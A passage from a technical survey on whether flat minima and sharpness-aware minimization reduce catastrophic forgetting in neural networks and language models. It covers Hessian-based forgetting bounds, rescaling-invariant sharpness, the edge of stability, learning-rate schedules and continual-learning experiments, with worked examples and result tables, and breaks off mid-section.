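Gradient projection changes each update to reduce interference with old tasks. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), described in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), keeps a few examples of every old task. If B's gradient conflicts with an old task's gradient, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that does not. At A's exact minimum, A's gradient is zero, so GEM leaves the first step unchanged. Suppose that step reaches (0.003, 0.004). With a = 100, A's gradient there is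 (0.3, 0.004), and after GEM's correction the next step runs almost entirely along y. Gradient projection memory, a later method, instead stores the directions that A's inputs span and removes any component along them from every update. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning*, found that this method protected old tasks better than two rival methods but left too little room for new tasks.

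A low learning rate shortens Δ if the number of steps stays the same, and it can also reduce how much a model's internal representations change before it reaches a given loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates. At equal loss on the fine-tuning data, the runs with higher rates scored worse on six tests of general ability. The change in internal representations per step grew in proportion to the learning rate, while the fall in loss grew more slowly, so larger steps caused more total change on the way to the same loss. Runs with equal loss can differ in how far they moved, so the high-rate runs may have had a longer Δ, a worse direction, or both.

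### Which way the later update points

A developer who trains A with SAM usually does not know what B will be. SAM lowers the loss at points uphill on A's batches, but B may move the weights in a different direction. For this reason, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) leave the slope term out of their training objective in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) raises a related objection to explanations based only on A's curvature: forgetting from the same minimum varies a lot with the choice of second task. The full formula allows for this because Δ depends on B, but the largest eigenvalue alone cannot explain it because it is the same for every B.

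Mirzadeh and colleagues treated Δ as a random direction relative to A's curvature. In a large network, that would suggest little forgetting of A, because a random direction has a directional sharpness close to the average curvature, which is tiny when only a few directions are sharp.

Real updates turn out to be far from random. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how the first update on B lined up with A's Hessian in several kinds of network. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, over 150 times the share that a random update would put there. The alignment appeared even when A was image classification and B was judging the sentiment of text. They split forgetting into three factors:

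forgetting ≈ ½ × alignment × |Δ|² × average curvature

Alignment is the directional sharpness divided by the average curvature. In ordinary training it was on the order of 1,000, so an update on B did about a thousand times as much damage as a random move of the same length.

Their explanation is that training on A leaves the weight matrices close to low rank. Because the signals and gradients for both tasks pass through these matrices, A's sharp directions and B's updates end up in the same small subspace. They proved this only for the first step on B, in linear networks, where B's data is a random rotation of A's, though their measurements cover more realistic networks.

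This alignment favours SAM in one respect, because if B tends to move along A's sharpest directions, removing curvature there should help most. But SAM could also lower the trace by flattening thousands of gentle directions that B hardly uses. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, gradient projection cut the alignment from about 1,000 to about 100 and reduced forgetting, even though the trace stayed the same or rose.

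Shu and colleagues study zeroth-order methods, which estimate a gradient by nudging the weights at random and comparing losses, so their steps scatter around the true gradient. For steps of equal average squared length, these methods cause less forgetting than ordinary gradient steps exactly when the ordinary direction has above-average curvature. In the example with a = 100, the average curvature is 50.5 but the curvature along (0.3, 0.4) is only 36.64, so a fully random step of the same length would raise the expected damage from 4.58 to 6.31.

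### Long updates and remaining slope

Curvature at θ may be a poor guide to the loss far from θ. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and prefers the right one by a log-odds of z, so that its loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 10 it is almost certain, and both the slope and the curvature are about 0.00005 in size. If training on B lowers z to −2, the Taylor expansion predicts that the loss will rise by 0.004, but it actually rises by 2.13. A confident model's loss can be extremely flat locally and still become steep further out, where SAM with a small radius would not detect it. The size of z protects the answer here, and Nguyen and colleagues accordingly require a wide margin between new and old answers as well as low curvature. The quadratic formula can also overestimate forgetting, as Watts and colleagues found it usually did in their fine-tuning runs.

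Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested how long a local description of A's loss stays useful. When a small network finished A, Kwapong stored its gradient and the 20 sharpest directions of its Hessian, then used them in the first 20 steps of B to predict which runs would forget most. On features from CIFAR-10 images, the predictions had a rank correlation with actual forgetting of 0.76 when forgetting was slow and 0.46 when it was fast. In the fast case, recomputing the same signal from A's data at the current weights gave 0.81, while storing 100 directions instead of 20 gave only 0.49. The stored description had enough detail, but it became less useful because the weights had moved outside the region it described.

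The slope term can matter too, mostly for short updates, because it grows with |Δ| while the curvature term grows with |Δ|². Suppose training on A stopped at x = 0.01 instead of 0, with a = 100. The gradient is then (1, 0), and the displacement (0.3, 0.4) adds slope damage of 0.3 to the curvature damage of 4.58. For a displacement a tenth as long, the slope term is 0.03 and the curvature term is 0.046, so the slope accounts for about 40% of the total damage. If training had stopped at x = −0.01, the slope term would be negative and offset part of the curvature damage.

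In Kwapong's slow-forgetting runs, when the network had learned its tasks to 97–99% average accuracy, the slope term made up 25–35% of the combined size of the slope and curvature terms after 20 steps. It made up 57% when average accuracy was only 78%. Still, on the well-learned tasks, only the curvature term predicted which runs forgot most, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.87. Peng and colleagues similarly found that the slope term captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. The curvature argument thus looks soundest for abilities the model had learned thoroughly before fine-tuning, and weaker for those it had only half learned.

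### Whose loss was flattened, and when

In the formula, H is the Hessian of A's loss at the weights where B begins. Using SAM while the model learns A can reduce the curvature H describes, but the flatness has to last until B starts. Ordinary training between the SAM phase and B could undo it, just as the early SAM phases in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments gave no lasting benefit to test error.

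When SAM is used only while the model learns B, it computes its uphill points from B's loss and tends to flatten that loss. If two runs start from the same weights and learn B, one with SAM and the other with AdamW, H is identical in both. Any difference in forgetting must therefore come from Δ or from the shape of A's loss further from those weights. The Taylor argument gives no reason to expect SAM to reduce forgetting of A in this case. This matters because a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can apply SAM only at this stage, unless some of the old data is available.

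Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the two stages separately, using methods other than SAM. They trained a small network on two versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Their "stable" regime used dropout (switching off random units during training), a falling learning rate and batches of 16, while their "plastic" regime used no dropout, a constant learning rate and batches of 256.

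| Training on A | Training on B | Forgetting of A | Largest eigenvalue for A | Length of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.19 | 73.1 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.21 | 174.4 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.72 | 74.7 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.73 | 178.4 |

With plastic training on B, using stable training on A cut forgetting from 19.37 to 4.77 and barely changed the length of Δ. This is good evidence for flattening A first. Using stable training only on B left A's curvature unchanged, shortened Δ by more than half, and cut forgetting from 19.37 to 12.45.

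However, the numbers do not fit the upper bound well. By ½λ|Δ|², the second row should show more forgetting than the third, but it shows far less. The displacements may have differed in direction, or the longer ones may have gone well beyond the region where the loss is quadratic. The stable regime also changes other things besides flatness, so the experiment doesn't show that flatness accounts for the whole benefit.

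Several things could make SAM on B reduce the forgetting of A, and the table illustrates the simplest, a shorter displacement. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that a flatter basin lets training stop closer to its starting point, though they note that the effect shrinks as training pushes B's loss lower. For example, suppose B's loss is ½c(x − 1)², and training starts at x = 0 and stops once the loss is below 0.02. With c = 100 it stops at x = 0.98, and with c = 1 at x = 0.8. SAM might also learn B less well in the same number of steps. In either case, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping might protect A as well with half the computation per step, so a fair test compares whole learning–forgetting frontiers.

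A and B may share sharp directions. In one example, A's loss is the trough from the previous section, ½(1 + y²)x², and B's loss is ½(1 + y²)(x − 0.5)². Training on B starts at x = 0, y = 2. With small steps, gradient descent ends near x = 0.5, y = 1.95, where A's loss is 0.60. If SAM then drifts along B's floor to y = 1, A's loss falls to 0.25, even though training on B uses no data from A.

The result depends on the overlap between the two tasks. If B's loss were ½(1 + (y − 4)²)(x − 0.5)² instead, SAM would drift towards y = 4, where A's loss is 2.13. Real tasks share some structure. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that two similar tasks relied on much the same weights throughout a network, and that even dissimilar tasks shared weights in the layers near the output. Two rounds of language-model training use the same weights and much the same language, so their sharp directions may overlap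 a good deal, but this is a guess about the tasks and does not follow from the Taylor argument.

The test for forgetting can also be misleading. If the test of old abilities resembles B, and SAM helps the model apply what it learns from B to new prompts, the score will be higher even if the model retains A no better.

*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) proposes using SAM on each task's loss in turn. If a model learns tasks A, B and C in that order, this should protect A during training on B, and B during training on C. It may not protect A during training on C, because that depends on the curvature of A's loss at the weights reached after training on B, and using SAM on B's loss is not designed to reduce that curvature. Deng and colleagues address this by computing the uphill point from the current data together with stored examples of earlier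 tasks, so their method flattens the old losses too but needs some of the old data.

Three measurements taken after training on B can distinguish most of these explanations: the remaining loss on B, the length of Δ, and the directional sharpness of A's loss along Δ. If SAM on B reduces forgetting of A while B's loss and the length of Δ match those of the ordinary run, then either A's loss curves less along SAM's Δ, or Δ ends outside the region where the quadratic formula holds.

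## Observational studies: what measured sharpness predicts

If flatness protects old knowledge, models with lower measured sharpness should forget less when developers fine-tune them. Many trained models are public, so researchers can look for this pattern without running SAM. They first need a sharpness measure that is comparable across models, because the usual measures can give very different values for two networks that behave identically.

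### Changing sharpness without changing the network

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. With one hidden layer, the network computes

output = ReLU(x·θ₁)·θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two layers. Multiplying θ₁ by a positive number α multiplies the ReLU's output by α, and dividing θ₂ by α cancels this. The network gives the same answer to every input, but its weights sit at a different point in the loss landscape. There, the curvatures within the first layer are smaller by a factor of α² and those within the second are larger by α².

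The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, w and v. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the loss is ½(vw − 1)², which is zero whenever vw = 1.

| | w = 1, v = 1 | w = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input x | x | x |
| Rows of the Hessian | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (0.01, 1) and (1, 100) |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue, adjusted for weight size | 2 | 2 |

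Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has rescaled copies whose largest eigenvalue is as large as one likes. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. All the copies do equally well on new data, so low curvature can't by itself be the reason a network does well. (Training doesn't pick among the copies at random, so sharpness might still correlate with test error in the networks that training actually produces.)

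The last row of the table uses a repair from Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all changes ε that satisfy

Σ (εᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

Each weight's change is measured relative to the weight's size, so a weight of 10 may move ten times as far as a weight of 1. Kwon and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling leaves the measure unchanged, and built a variant of SAM that searches for its uphill point within the adjusted region.

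They also compared the two measures on networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout. They computed the rank correlation between each measure and the gap between test and training loss. The correlation is 1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the larger gap, and −1 if it always has the smaller one. It was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. When only weight decay varied, it was −0.297 for ordinary sharpness, meaning that sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps, and 0.534 for adaptive sharpness. Weight decay changes the size of the weights, and ordinary sharpness does not separate the effect of weight size from curvature.

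### Why scale still matters for forgetting

For forgetting, the relevant quantity is ΔᵀHΔ, from the Taylor argument. Rescaling the displacement along with the weights does not change this quantity. In the example, a change of (0.002, 0.002) to the first copy corresponds to (0.02, 0.0002) in the second, and both raise the output from 1 to 1.004.

But ordinary optimisers don't rescale their steps this way. Suppose new training asks for an output of 1.2 instead of 1, and gradient descent takes one step with a learning rate of 0.01. The first copy's weights move by (0.002, 0.002), and its output rises to 1.004. The second copy's weights move by (0.0002, 0.02), and its output rises to 1.2. The second copy's loss on the old task is now 0.02, about 2,500 times that of the first. AdamW doesn't remove the difference either. If its first step moves every weight by 0.002, the outputs are 1.004 and 1.020.

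Dinh and colleagues' objection is therefore weaker against explanations of forgetting than against explanations of test error. Two networks that behave identically can forget at different speeds, and their unadjusted curvature helps predict which one forgets faster. Adaptive sharpness would not help, because it is the same for both networks.

The same example shows why comparing models at a single learning rate can mislead. The second copy forgot more after one step because it learned more in that step. If training continues until both copies output 1.2, both have an old-task loss of 0.02. Real networks have many inputs and weights and can fit the new data in different ways, so their old-task losses may still differ. Still, some of the extra forgetting in a sharp model may come from a learning rate that is too high for it.

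### Sharpness and test error

Researchers spent years asking whether models at flat minima do better on new data before they looked at forgetting in language models. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest check of adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They wanted a measure unaffected by rescaling because transformers, the type of network behind language models, can also be rescaled without changing their output, for example by multiplying one of the matrices that compute attention by a number and dividing its partner by the same number.

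Their main measure was the largest rise in loss over groups of 256 training examples when each weight could change by at most a fixed fraction of its size. They computed it with and without a correction for the scale of the model's outputs, since a classifier can look flatter just by becoming more confident. They also tried average-case measures and several sizes of weight change.

| Models | What varied between them | Relation between sharpness and test error |
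|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, including the original | Fine-tuning settings, such as learning rate | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on three altered versions of it |
| 50 versions of BERT, an early language model | Random seed in fine-tuning | Weak, at most 0.04 |
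| 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation | Strong among convolutional networks with the same augmentation, but not across groups |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one of the correlations between sharpness and test error for vision transformers was −0.68, meaning that sharper models tended to make fewer errors. Models whose sharpness differed tenfold could also have the same test error. The BERT models had nearly equal scores on the task they trained on, but their accuracy on one part of a harder test ranged from 5% to 55%, and sharpness did not distinguish the more accurate models from the less accurate ones.

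The CLIP result bears most directly on forgetting. Fine-tuning with higher learning rates produced models that were flatter on ImageNet but did worse on sketches and other unusual pictures. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to larger changes in the features that CLIP had learned from its much bigger original dataset, so the flatter models had probably forgotten more. This doesn't contradict the Taylor argument, which concerns the curvature of the old loss before fine-tuning, because the study measured the new loss afterwards. But it does show that flatness on the new task is poor evidence that a model has kept its old abilities.

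They doubt that any one measure of sharpness could work for all data. In a diagonal linear network, a suitably adjusted average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those values. The average predicts generalisation well when only a few inputs matter, and the worst case predicts it better when nearly all of them do. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) later reported, similarly, that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks, and proposed treating sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is.

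### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

Interest in the sharpness of language models grew after Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported "catastrophic overtraining" in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task.

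The base model improved throughout pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions did not. The version fine-tuned from the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the one from the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. On several tests, it scored about the same as the version from the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. When the team taught the model to handle images instead, its score on the new task held up, but some of its older abilities declined.

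The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline starts.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as token count. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern on mathematics, code and question answering. At high fine-tuning learning rates, the final loss on pretraining data first fell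 with longer pretraining and then rose, because the added fragility eventually outweighed the improvement in the base model.

Choosing the best learning rate for each new task removed the problem in some cases, but loss on the pretraining data still eventually rose for four of the six fine-tuning datasets. How much tuning helps depends on how the best rate changes with longer pretraining. If the model can then learn the new task at a much lower rate, the smaller steps compensate for its greater fragility.

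Their theory offers a reason for the fragility. A two-layer linear network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If the features have strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > …, learning the nth one changes the loss of the noisy network by about

2dγ²σₙ − σₙ²

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise in each weight. The second term is the gain from learning the feature, and the first is the damage that noise does through the weights that now carry it. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24 overall, but one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining only weak features remain to be learned, so each one adds more fragility than it is worth once something disturbs the weights.

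### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The learning rate itself may also control sharpness. In a direction with curvature a, the gradient is ax, where x is the displacement from the bottom of the valley. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step crosses the valley and lands closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands further away. The steps start to grow when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

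Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the largest eigenvalue while they trained networks with gradient descent on the full dataset. It tended to rise while it was below 2/η, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. In one image network trained with steps small enough that it never reached 2/η, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At ordinary learning rates it rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. Training should then blow up according to the quadratic formula, but in this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss went up and down from step to step and still fell over longer periods.

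A high learning rate effectively caps sharpness. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training a network at η = 2/200 until its largest eigenvalue settled near 200, then cutting the rate to 2/300. The eigenvalue began to climb at once and stopped near 300. They don't know why networks tend to sharpen in the first place.

Annealing a language model also cuts the learning rate, so it should let sharpness rise. The formula 2/η doesn't apply exactly, because language models train on small batches with AdamW. With small batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, though the learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it. Sharpness can also fall under cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, as it did at the end of training in Cohen and colleagues' classifiers when the networks became very confident. This exception probably matters less for language models, because they see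 most of their data only once or a few times and remain uncertain about most next tokens.

### Sharpness and forgetting as the learning rate falls

Rofin and colleagues looked for this rise in five language models with public pretraining checkpoints. Finding the largest eigenvalue takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters, so as a proxy they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and averaged the result over about 4,000 texts and ten draws of noise.

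For small noise, this proxy reflects the average curvature over all directions, so it measures something closer to the trace than to the largest eigenvalue. In Pythia-14m, a model small enough for the exact calculation, the proxy and the largest eigenvalue followed each other closely through pretraining. It is unknown whether they do so in models hundreds of times larger.

The proxy rose during pretraining in all five models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. In both, the proxy stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

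Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on six general tests. SmolLM3's forgetting increased suddenly when its pretraining learning rate began to fall. The angle between its internal representations before and after fine-tuning was steady while the learning rate was constant, then jumped at the same point. This suggests that the number of training tokens alone doesn't make models fragile, because forgetting should then have grown throughout the constant phase.

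Springer and colleagues' small models seem to conflict with that, because they became more fragile with more tokens even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. But with the same shape of schedule, a run of 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps below any given rate as a run of 4 billion. The small-model experiments therefore match the final rate but not the time spent at low rates, so either the extra tokens or the extra time at low rates could explain the fragility. These may also be the same explanation, if a low rate is what allows a model to learn weak and fragile features.

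### What a single training run cannot establish

Any two quantities that only rise during training have a rank correlation of 1, whether or not one affects the other. A later checkpoint is sharper and forgets more, but it has also been trained on more tokens, reached a lower loss and changed the size of its weights. The SmolLM3 result is better evidence than a smooth trend because the jump came at a time the developers chose, when they decayed the learning rate. But decay might increase forgetting by some route other than sharpness, and developers often switch to more selective data in the same phase. Rofin and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational, and that a proper test would retrain part of the run with a different schedule.

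Measuring forgetting as a drop in accuracy can add to the correlation. A better base model has more accuracy to lose, so it may drop further than an earlier checkpoint and still end up no worse. The OLMo-1B comparison avoids this problem because the final scores themselves went down.

Comparing checkpoints at a single fine-tuning rate can mislead, as in the two-weight example. When Rofin and colleagues held the rate fixed, later checkpoints were more likely to overshoot at each step, and their representations turned further per step. Raising the rate on a single checkpoint had the same effects. A developer could therefore avoid at least part of the harm by fine-tuning the sharper model at a lower rate, so a fair comparison needs to test each checkpoint at several rates.

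The noise proxy also measures average curvature, so it gives little information about particular directions. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning updates point disproportionately along the sharpest directions, and average curvature could rise without much change in curvature along those directions. To test whether sharpness itself causes forgetting, experimenters have to change it while holding the token count, data and schedule fixed, as researchers try to do in later pretraining experiments with SAM.

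### Pretraining without decay

Comparing separate runs that differ only in learning-rate schedule avoids some of these problems. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, using either a standard decaying schedule or a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They fine-tuned each model on Tulu 3, a broad mixture of instructions, and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate between 0.0000005 and 0.001. The table gives the constant schedule's result minus the best result from any decaying schedule.

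| Setting | Loss before SFT | Average score before SFT | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant schedule was worse before fine-tuning and better after it in every row. The gains are small, but they are so consistent that they are unlikely to be due to chance. The search over fine-tuning learning rates also addresses the concern that a badly chosen rate produced them.

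The evidence that sharpness is the reason is weaker. By the end of pretraining, the models with decay had a Hessian trace two to three times as high as the model without it. Across the schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the trace and the score after SFT was −0.709. With only seven schedules, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 7% of the time.

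Yano and colleagues did not measure forgetting either. Their score after SFT combines instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness, so a model could score higher by learning the new material better. Annealing also lowers the loss, and fine-tuning at a low learning rate may give the model trained without decay some of the benefit that the others had already received. The results are a good reason to reconsider learning-rate decay, but weaker evidence that models at flat minima retain more.

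### Lower learning rates in fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a base model can't change its pretraining schedule, but can choose the fine-tuning learning rate. Lowering that rate is the first remedy to try because, unlike SAM, it adds no computation per step. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities while performance in the target subject stayed comparable.

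Rofin and colleagues saw the benefit even between runs with equal fine-tuning loss, so it does not come only from stopping short. In their Tulu 3 runs, most of the forgetting happened near the start of fine-tuning, and old abilities then stayed about level.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found a critical learning rate above which old abilities decline sharply. Most of the decline was on tests that require the model to write an answer, such as mathematics, code and instruction following. Suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, and the same held for Qwen2.5-14B. Below the critical rate, smaller batches generally matched or improved the gains without extra forgetting.

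A very low learning rate can also limit how well the model learns the new task. In the same experiments, a third pass through the data at a low rate still did not match two passes at a higher one. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low rates need many more steps, and that mixing in pretraining data allows a high rate without much forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. Its method instead divides the rate by the square root of the batch's loss, because the forgetting in one step is at most proportional to the rate times that square root. A batch with a loss of 4 therefore gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. This slows training at the start, when the new data are least familiar, and allows it to speed up later.

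Lower learning rates don't always help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), briefly training Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning did more harm at the lower of two learning rates.

| | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7% | 64.2% |
| Rate 0.00005, one pass | 44.3% | 54.3% |
| Rate 0.00001, one pass | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| Rate 0.00001, two passes | 39.0% | 41.6% |

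The model trained at the lower rate may have learned to write long solutions before it learned to finish them, which would hurt its answers to unrelated prompts. If so, the low IFEval scores reflect a half-learned style more than lost knowledge, and longer training might restore them. A single low rate is therefore not a safe default, and AdamW tested at only one learning rate is a weak baseline for SAM.

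## Experiments on small networks trained on a sequence of tasks

Small image networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train one twice on the same tasks, change only the optimiser, and compare how much it forgets. Researchers can't isolate the effect of sharpness by comparing public language-model checkpoints, which differ in too many other ways. Much of the early evidence that SAM reduces forgetting comes from small-network experiments of this kind in continual learning.

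### How the experiments measure forgetting

The experimenter divides a dataset into tasks, for example the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, and trains a network on them one after another. After each task, the network takes the tests for all the tasks so far. With three tasks, the accuracies might be:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | |
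| After task 2 | 70 | 88 | |
| After task 3 | 60 | 75 | 86 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, 73.7. Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, 88, and measures how well the network performed on each task right after training on it. Forgetting is the average drop from an earlier task's best score to its final score, here (30 + 13)/2 = 21.5. Some papers report average anytime accuracy, the mean of the three row averages, which is 80.9.

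If each task scores best right after the network trains on it, then for T tasks

final accuracy = learning accuracy − forgetting × (T − 1)/T

A method can raise final accuracy by helping the network learn each task better initially, without reducing forgetting. The argument for flat minima is that they reduce forgetting, so final accuracy alone is a poor test of it.

The difficulty also depends on whether the network is given the task's identity during the test. In a task-incremental test it is, and the network chooses only among that task's five classes. In a class-incremental test it chooses among all the classes so far, so by the end random guessing is 1% accurate instead of 20%. A network whose outputs are biased towards the newest classes will do badly on a class-incremental test even if it can still tell the old classes apart.

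### Wider minima without SAM

In the same study as the two-task experiment with "stable" and "plastic" training described earlier, Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on 20 tasks in a row. For these longer sequences, the stable regime started with a high learning rate and lowered it after each task. They used a network with two layers of 256 units for the digit tasks and a smaller version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, for CIFAR-100.

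| Tasks | Final accuracy, plastic | Final accuracy, stable | Best accuracy, plastic | Best accuracy, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 44.4 | 80.1 | 95 | 89 |
| Rotated digits | 46.3 | 70.8 | 96 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 70 | 68 |

The last two columns show final accuracy plus forgetting, which equals the average of each task's best score. Stable training greatly reduced forgetting and reached higher final accuracy than EWC on all three benchmarks. But it learned the new tasks less well, by about 15 points on the rotated digits. The falling learning rate may explain part of both effects, because it makes later updates smaller.

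### Pretrained networks and SAM

Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, first asked whether pretrained networks forget less than those starting from random weights. They used task-incremental tests and averaged the results over five task orders. For the image experiments, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet after removing 267 classes that overlapped with CIFAR-100.

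Pretraining greatly reduced forgetting. On a sequence of five image datasets (two of digits, and one each of letters, clothing and everyday objects), forgetting was 51.5 points from a random start and 38.3 from a pretrained one. On five text datasets, DistilBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, forgot 36.7 points from a random start and 16.7 from a pretrained one. The pretrained networks also reached flatter minima. The team measured sharpness as the largest percentage rise in loss within a small box around the weights, searching only 100 random dimensions. On the image sequence, sharpness was 2.1 from a random start and 0.1 from a pretrained one.

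They then trained on every task using SAM with a radius of 0.05, the default for images. The table splits the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, into its two sources.

| Start and tasks | Change in final accuracy | From less forgetting | From better learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, five image datasets | +13.9 | +10.9 | +3.0 |
| Random, CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | +10.0 | +10.6 | −0.5 |
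| Pretrained, five image datasets | +13.2 | +12.7 | +0.5 |
| Pretrained, CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | +6.3 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| Pretrained DistilBERT, five text datasets | +2.1 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Pretrained RoBERTa, 15 text datasets | +2.3 | +5.2 | −3.0 |

Nearly all the gain came from less forgetting, so this is the best evidence for SAM among the small-network studies. The benefit was much smaller on text than on images. RoBERTa, another small language model, also learned the 15 tasks less well with SAM, so it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

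Mehta and colleagues also compared SAM with the stable regime, which is well-tuned ordinary training. They used their three image benchmarks and started from both random and pretrained weights. The stable regime had higher final accuracy in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three, so SAM was not clearly better. SAM was more convenient, because the search for stable settings took 48 runs on a single dataset.

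The sharpness measurements support the flatness explanation only for networks that started from random weights. On the five image datasets, SAM cut sharpness in those networks from 2.1 to 0.7. In pretrained networks, sharpness stayed at 0.1, and it rose slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3, when measured in a box twice as wide. Yet SAM still reduced their forgetting from 38.3 to 25.6 points. The measurements used 100 random dimensions and may have missed the few sharp directions along which later tasks move the weights, or SAM may have reduced forgetting by shortening or redirecting those moves. This gap in the evidence matters because the pretrained case is the one that resembles fine-tuning.

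### Starting from a flat or a sharp minimum

In a more controlled experiment, Mehta and colleagues pretrained networks on photographs of house numbers, varying only the sharpness of the minima. They trained one group with SAM and the other with Nudged-SGD, which takes steps a hundredth of the normal size along the 20 sharpest directions and tends to end at sharper minima. The two groups reached almost the same accuracy, 92.0% with SAM and 92.4% with Nudged-SGD, but their largest Hessian eigenvalues averaged 339 and 1,417 respectively.

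All the networks then learned handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each. The table shows how much they forgot of the earlier digit tasks, averaged over 25 task orders.

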